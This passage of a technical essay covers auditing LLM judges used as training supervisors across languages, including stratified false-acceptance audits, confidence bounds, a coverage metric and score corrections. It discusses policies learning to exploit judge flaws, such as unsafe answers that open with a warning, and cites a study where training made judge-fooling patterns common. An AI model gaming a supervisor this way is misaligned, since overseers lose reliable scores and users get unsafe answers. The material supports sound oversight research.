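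The run with the Swahili target comes closest to a direct test of displacement. It kept the training pairs and changed only the signal, and unsafe Swahili answers rose from 37.8% to 81.9%. This shows that a bad signal can make a policy much less safe. But the change affected every language at once, and the method directly set how strongly the policy should prefer the safe answer. In displacement, the policy would learn on its own that a supervisor accepts unsafe answers in one language.

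### An experiment to separate them

The experiment would train copies of one policy on the same English and Swahili requests. All copies would have the same accurate supervisor in English, and only the supervision of Swahili answers would differ between them. Before and after training, Swahili speakers would count the unsafe answers to a separate set of requests.

| Swahili supervision | Result | What it would support |
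|---|---|---|
| Same score for every answer | English improves, Swahili stays the same | Failed transfer |
| Same score for every answer | English improves, Swahili gets worse | Displacement caused by penalties in English |
| Accurate | Swahili improves | Neglect that a useful signal can repair |
| Accepts one kind of unsafe answer | That kind becomes more common than before training and than in the other runs | Displacement caused by rewards in Swahili |

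If every Swahili answer gets the same score, the policy learns nothing directly about Swahili, so any change in its Swahili answers must come from the English training. That change could be a general loss of Swahili ability rather than a shift in unsafe behaviour, so researchers would also have to test ordinary Swahili tasks. Another run with accurate supervision and several times as many Swahili requests would show how much the lack of data limits the policy.

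In the last kind of run, the supervisor's errors should be systematic, not random. A realistic error would be to accept unsafe answers that begin with a warning, as the judge in the joint testing exercise often did. The untrained policy would also have to produce such answers sometimes.

Each kind of run would need repeating. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same Greek model three times, changing only the random seed, and its accuracy varied by 7.7 points. Their formula for the number of runs needed to detect a difference $\Delta$ with 90% probability is

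$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, 4.4 points in their case. If unsafe answers varied as much, detecting a rise from 12% to 20% would take about seven runs of each kind.

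## Measuring how much of a model's behaviour is well supervised

Suppose a supervisor passes 2% of bad outputs in 95% of a model's use and 40% of them in the other 5%. If bad outputs are equally common everywhere, the overall false-acceptance rate is

$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 3.9\%$$

A developer who saw only the 3.9% would probably be satisfied, even though 5% of use accounts for just over half of the bad outputs that get through. A more useful figure would be the share of use for which someone has checked the supervisor and found it accurate enough. Measures of consistency between languages can't replace that check, because a judge can be consistently wrong. The Language Consistency Index also compares score gaps rather than counting the bad answers that pass.

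### How to audit a supervisor

An audit measures the false-acceptance rate separately in each stratum:

1. Divide the model's use into strata and estimate each one's share from a random sample of real requests. Choose the highest acceptable false-acceptance rate before seeing any results.
2. Have the current policy answer requests from each stratum.
3. Have people who know both the language and the subject label the answers good or bad, without seeing the supervisor's verdicts.
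4. Run the supervisor on the bad answers, with the same prompt and settings as in training, and count how many it accepts.
5. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the false-acceptance rate.
6. Repeat the audit as the policy changes.

An audit has to use the policy's own answers because a supervisor's error rates depend on whose answers it checks. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded two models' answers to the same biology questions. $J$ (1 minus the sum of the two error rates) was 0.38 for the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for those of Gemma 3 12B, which is close to guessing. In mathematics, the two values were 0.52 and 0.40. Error rates measured on one policy's answers may therefore be a poor guide to the error rates for another policy, or for the same policy after more training.

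Labelling mistakes can easily distort the measured rate at which a supervisor accepts bad answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are bad and the supervisor accepts 2 of them, a rate of 2%. If the annotators also mislabel 18 of the 900 good answers as bad, the supervisor will rightly accept about 17 of those. The audit would then count 19 acceptances among 118 "bad" answers, or 16%. A second expert should recheck the accepted answers that the first expert labelled bad. The second expert should also recheck some of the accepted answers labelled good, because the first expert can miss the same mistakes as the supervisor.

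For step 5, suppose the supervisor accepts $x$ of $n$ bad outputs. The exact upper bound $u$, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, is the rate at which a result this low or lower would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} u^k (1-u)^{n-k} = 0.05$$

If the supervisor accepts none of the bad outputs, this simplifies to $(1-u)^n = 0.05$. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to the chance that a model writes something harmful. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the more familiar error bars, which assume a bell curve, are usually too narrow below a few hundred items. For example, when a supervisor accepts 0 of 20 bad outputs, they give a margin of error of zero.

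The sixth step matters most during training. Lyu and colleagues could predict which flaw a policy would exploit first, but not always which one would replace it. They measured propensity from 4,000 answers for each combination of starting policy and problem set, about 5% of the number a policy wrote in one training run. A program could sort those answers. An audit that needs a Swahili-speaking doctor is much harder to repeat, so a developer might repeat it only at fixed intervals and whenever the reward jumps.

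### Coverage

*Coverage* adds up the shares of use in which the upper bound is below the chosen limit. If $w_s$ is the share of use in stratum $s$, $u_s$ is the upper bound there and $L$ is the limit, then

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{s\,:\,u_s < L} w_s$$

Coverage in this sense is a working measure and not an established statistic. The example below uses a limit of 10% and one-sided 95% bounds:

| Stratum | Share of use | Bad outputs accepted | Observed rate | Upper bound | Below 10%? |
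|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions in English | 80% | 6 of 600 | 1% | 2% | Yes |
| Medical questions in English | 15% | 12 of 300 | 4% | 6% | Yes |
| Medical questions in Swahili | 5% | 0 of 20 | 0% | 14% | No |

Coverage is 80% + 15% = 95%. The Swahili stratum has the best observed rate, with none of its 20 bad outputs accepted, but it fails because 20 is too small a sample. A supervisor that accepts 13% of bad outputs would still have about a 6% chance of accepting none of 20. If the supervisor rejected nine more bad outputs without accepting any, the bound would fall below 10%.

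Whether a check passes can depend on the limit chosen for its error rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports a check that wrongly admitted none of 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. The check passed because this bound was below the 20% limit set in advance. The paper notes that the result doesn't mean the evaluator has no false positives, and that it doesn't extend to kinds of component outside the test.

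A developer could also raise coverage by redrawing the strata. If the two medical strata were merged, the supervisor would have accepted 12 of 320 bad outputs, which gives a bound of about 6%. Coverage would rise to 100% without any new evidence about Swahili. The strata, like the limit, therefore need to be fixed before the audit.

With many strata, some will pass by luck. If 100 supervisors each had a true rate of exactly 10%, up to five would be expected to pass a test at 95% confidence. To keep the chance of even one false pass below 5%, a developer can divide the 5% by the number of strata. For 100 strata, each bound then needs 99.95% confidence, and the smallest sample that can pass rises from 29 bad outputs to 73.

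A supervisor that rejected everything would have a coverage of 100%, so coverage needs to be reported with false-rejection rates. The smaller HaloGuard filter, for example, blocked more than two thirds of harmless requests in its Indian language group. Coverage also treats all mistakes as equally serious, even though a developer may want a 1% limit for medical doses and a looser one for film recommendations.

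### How many labels an audit needs

The number of bad outputs needed depends on the question. To estimate a rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, an audit needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.03^2} \approx 385$$

bad outputs per stratum. To rule out a rate above 1%, it needs 299 bad outputs with no acceptances, a figure that Kaur (2026) also derives in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A single acceptance raises the requirement to about 470. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 bad outputs with no acceptances.

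An audit with the smallest sample that allows a pass will often fail a good supervisor. A supervisor that accepts 5% of bad outputs is well within the 10% limit, but has only a 23% chance of accepting none in a sample of 29. The audit needs about 240 bad outputs to give that supervisor a 90% chance of passing.

These figures are for bad outputs only, and annotators have to read many good ones to find them. If 10% of the policy's answers are bad, finding 300 bad ones means reading about 3,000 answers, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. Fifty languages, ten subjects and four types of task would make 2,000 strata, with 6 million answers to read. No developer is likely to do that, so most small strata will remain uncovered unless they share a supervisor problem that someone can test with less work. Bad outputs also become harder to find as the policy improves. If only 1% of its answers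 were bad, finding 300 bad ones would mean reading about 30,000.

When failures are very rare, even a perfect test result is weak evidence. In Kaur's example, a system that fails 0.1% of the time is 0.77 times as likely to get through 520 trials without a failure as one that fails 0.05% of the time. Kaur proposes using tests that a bad system usually fails and a good one usually passes. Auditors testing a supervisor could concentrate on the kinds of mistake it is most likely to miss, though the resulting rate would no longer describe ordinary use.

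### When the bad outputs are too similar

All these calculations assume that the bad outputs are independent. Ten wrong answers to the same question may repeat one mistake, and a supervisor that misses the mistake in one answer may miss it in all ten.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of such repetition using mathematics problems generated from templates. When each sample had 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across samples. When each sample had ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

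The standard correction divides the sample size by the *design effect*:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of items from each source and $\rho$ is the correlation between items from the same source. Qiu found $\rho \approx 0.74$ for the templates, so 100 problems in groups of ten gave only about as much information as 13 independent ones. For programming tasks from the same code repository, $\rho$ was about 0.04.

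Suppose the 300 bad medical answers in the coverage example came from 30 questions with ten answers each. If $\rho$ were 0.74, they would count as about 39 independent answers. The upper bound would rise from 6% to about 14%, and coverage would fall from 95% to 80%. If $\rho$ were 0.04, the stratum would still pass. Qiu measured whether a model solved the problems, not whether a judge accepted its wrong answers, so auditors can't assume either value. The safest approach is to take one bad answer per question.

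### Other ways to combine the strata

*Worst-stratum error* is the highest false-acceptance rate in any stratum. It gives small languages the same weight as large ones, so a developer cannot use a good result in English to offset a bad one in Swahili. In the coverage example, English medical questions have the highest observed rate, at 4%, but Swahili medical questions have the highest upper bound, at 14%. Choosing the worst stratum by observed rate therefore picks out the English questions, even though the rate for the Swahili ones is the least certain.

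Worst-stratum error is also sensitive to chance. Suppose the supervisor's true rate of accepting bad outputs is 5% in each of 50 strata, and an audit checks 20 bad outputs per stratum. More often than not, the supervisor will accept at least four of the 20 in some stratum, making the worst-stratum error appear to be 20% or more. The measure works best for a short list of strata with large samples.

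*Exposure-weighted error* takes into account how often the policy produces bad outputs. If $p_s$ is the policy's propensity in a stratum and $f_s$ is the false-acceptance rate, the share of all answers that are bad and accepted is

$$E = \sum_s w_s\, p_s\, f_s$$

Suppose the propensities in the example are 5% for general English questions, 10% for English medical questions and 40% for Swahili medical questions. If we use the upper bounds as the false-acceptance rates, $E$ is about 0.45%. Swahili medical questions make up only 5% of use but contribute about three fifths of $E$, so a developer deciding where to collect more labels would start with them.

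An estimate of the risk to users should weight each term by its share of use, while an estimate of the risk of exploitation in training should weight each term by its share of training requests. For exploitation, it is better to examine the terms separately than to rely on their sum, because a policy can exploit one flaw while the total stays low. Lyu and colleagues also found that an average over similar flaws can mislead. When they grouped the answers that fool judges by family, a particular string's acceptance rate could differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points.

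The word "coverage" has another meaning in *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a policy learns from a fixed record of past actions instead of trying new ones. A coverage coefficient there compares how often the policy would take an action in a given situation with how often the record contains it:

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $d$ is the frequency of action $a$ in situation $s$ under the policy, and $\mu$ is its frequency in the record. A small coefficient is good. If the policy does something that never appears in the record, the coefficient is infinite and the data give no guarantee about the result.

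An audit has a similar ratio between each stratum's share of use and its share of the labelled bad outputs. In the example, Swahili has 5% of use but only 20 of the 920 bad outputs, or 2.2%, for a ratio of 2.3, the highest of the three. The supervisor accepted 18 of the 920, about 2%. If that were its exact average rate on outputs distributed like the audit sample, its average rate in actual use could be at most 2.3 times as high, or about 4.5%. (This treats shares of use as shares of bad outputs.)

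The coefficient measures whether the data are in the right places, but a supervisor's coverage also depends on what the data show. A stratum with 1,000 labels and a false-acceptance rate of 40% would have a good coefficient but fail the audit. Some offline reinforcement learning algorithms use pessimistic value estimates for actions that the data barely cover, which keeps the policy from drifting towards them. A developer could similarly reduce the reward in strata where the supervisor's upper bound is high, although a penalty applied equally to every answer in a GRPO group would have no effect.

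### Correcting a judge's totals

An audit estimates how often a judge makes mistakes. A developer can use the same kind of labelled sample to correct the judge's overall scores. If the judge accepts a share $p$ of all answers, its false-acceptance rate is $f$ and its false-rejection rate is $r$, then the true share of good answers is

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{1 - f - r}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In one of their examples, the judge has a false-acceptance rate of 30% and a false-rejection rate of 10%. If 40% of the answers are good, this judge accepts 54%, and the formula recovers the true figure: (0.54 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.40. This judge's uncorrected score is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when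 it is above.

The correction can make an estimate worse if the error rates come from another language. For example, a judge might accept 5% of bad answers and reject 10% of good ones in English, but accept 40% of bad answers and reject 20% of good ones in Swahili. If half the Swahili answers are good, the judge accepts 60% of all Swahili answers. Correcting this figure with the Swahili error rates gives the true share of good answers, 50%, but using the English rates gives 65%, which is less accurate than the uncorrected 60%.

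Fiedler found this problem in real data. On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, it estimated that Gemma was 33 points less accurate, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

*Prediction-powered inference* does not assume that error rates carry over. It takes the judge's average over many answers and adds the average difference between human labels and the judge's verdicts on a small random sample. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of 5,000 Swahili answers. On a random sample of 200 of them, the judge accepts 62% but people accept only 45%. The judge's acceptance rate is 17 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for all 5,000 is 60% − 17 points = 43%.

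A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{y} + \lambda(\bar{z}_{\text{all}} - \bar{z}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the human average on the sample and the two values of $\bar{z}$ are the judge's averages. With $\lambda$ = 1, this is the original method. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the estimate is 45% + 0.5 × (60% − 62%) = 44%. PPI++ chooses $\lambda$ from the data. If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ is near zero and the estimate is close to the human average. Fiedler's tests favoured PPI++, but it did not fully solve the biology problem. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

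The gain in precision depends on how well the judge's scores correlate with people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations in which the squared correlation was 0.4. Adding the judge's scores then improved precision about as much as having 1.5 times as many human labels would, for example 300 instead of 200. Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use if the squared correlation is below 0.2, and sets a minimum of 15 human labels. The method therefore helps least in languages where judges are weak, which are often the ones with the fewest annotators.

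The Rogan-Gladen correction has a similar limit. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right more than about 85% of the time before the corrected score can be more precise than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers was good enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier test. They also estimate that about 200 labels can give a confidence interval less than 10 points wide when nearly all the answers are bad. For the same judge, their formula implies that about 640 labels are needed when half the answers are good.

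A judge's ratings still need a correction even when they agree closely with people's. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a short scale, the risk of finding a difference that did not exist was highest when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, a level researchers often call almost perfect. A judge can agree with people on most answers and still slightly favour one of the systems being compared.

Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample. If annotators label only the answers that look suspicious, the measured difference will not apply to the rest. Auditors who choose new items based on earlier results need a special version of the method, such as the one *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops for comparing models. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different share of good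 answers from the full set, while the Rogan-Gladen formula still works if the judge's error rates stay the same. A fresh random sample from the current policy in each stratum meets both conditions.

Both methods correct the total but leave the judge's verdict on each answer unchanged, so they improve the evaluation without fixing the training signal. A developer can learn that only 43% of Swahili answers are good, but training will continue to reward the 60% that the judge accepts until a better supervisor is used.

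### What can defeat an audit

Translating test items is a common shortcut, but it can give the wrong error rates. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose between human-written text and a machine-translated version in 30 languages, with 200 items in each. They counted only the choices that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two texts. GPT-4o favoured the machine-translated text most strongly in languages with little data, even though the translations sometimes distorted the meaning.

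An audit that translated bad English answers into Swahili could overestimate false acceptance, because the judge rates their style highly, or underestimate it, because English mistakes may be easier to spot than those the policy makes in Swahili. Using the policy's own Swahili answers removes part of the problem. The requests should also come from Swahili speakers, since translated requests may lead the policy to write differently.

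A shortage of annotators is harder to work around. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that developers must validate the choice of judge and prompt in each language before deployment, but for many languages it is difficult to find even a few speakers who can assess medical or legal advice. Annotators may also be unfamiliar with the dialect of an answer. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends documenting each evaluator's language skills and subject expertise. A Swahili speaker could translate an answer for a doctor to assess, but the translator might correct a mistake that the doctor should see.

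When experts are scarce, auditors can test a supervisor by planting errors in good answers. For example, an expert approves 50 answers, and a Swahili speaker then swaps the words for salt and sugar or changes a dose in each. Every altered answer is known to be bad, so no one has to search thousands of answers for mistakes. The audit measures how well the supervisor catches those particular errors. It can show that a supervisor is weak, but a good result would not justify counting the stratum as covered, because the policy may make other mistakes.

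Mixed-language text is hard to assign to strata based on language. A request might be half Swahili and half English, and the tools that sort requests by language often mislabel such requests, as Zhou, Resck and colleagues found with Hindi and English. An audit that relies on such a tool may count mixed requests in a well-supervised stratum, although the supervisor may handle them badly. Common mixtures should have their own strata, and people should check a sample of the automatic labels.

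The list of strata may also be incomplete. Any use outside it should count as uncovered, so the shares of the listed strata should not be scaled up to 100%. A random sample of requests can show how much is missing. If reviewers read 1,000 requests and find none outside the list, they can be 95% confident that unlisted use is below about 0.3%. This estimate covers only current use. Users may avoid asking medical questions in Swahili because the answers are poor, in which case the stratum's small share reflects the problem the audit is supposed to find.

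*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's confidence using multicalibration, which searches for groups of cases where the judge is systematically too confident or not confident enough. The method can find groups that nobody listed, but only if their pattern of errors is recoverable from a numerical representation of the text. If the representation barely distinguishes Swahili from a related language, or a correct dose from a wrong one, the method can't find errors that depend on that difference. It also needs labelled examples, so it can't find errors in a language that is missing from them.

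Before training, some flaws will be too rare to find in any stratum. The policy that Lyu and colleagues trained almost never produced patterns that fool the judge until they taught it to. A sample of 300 bad outputs would probably have contained none of these patterns, and the supervisor could have passed the audit while accepting most answers that used them. Training can make such a pattern common within a few hundred steps, so a coverage figure applies only to the policy that the auditors sampled.
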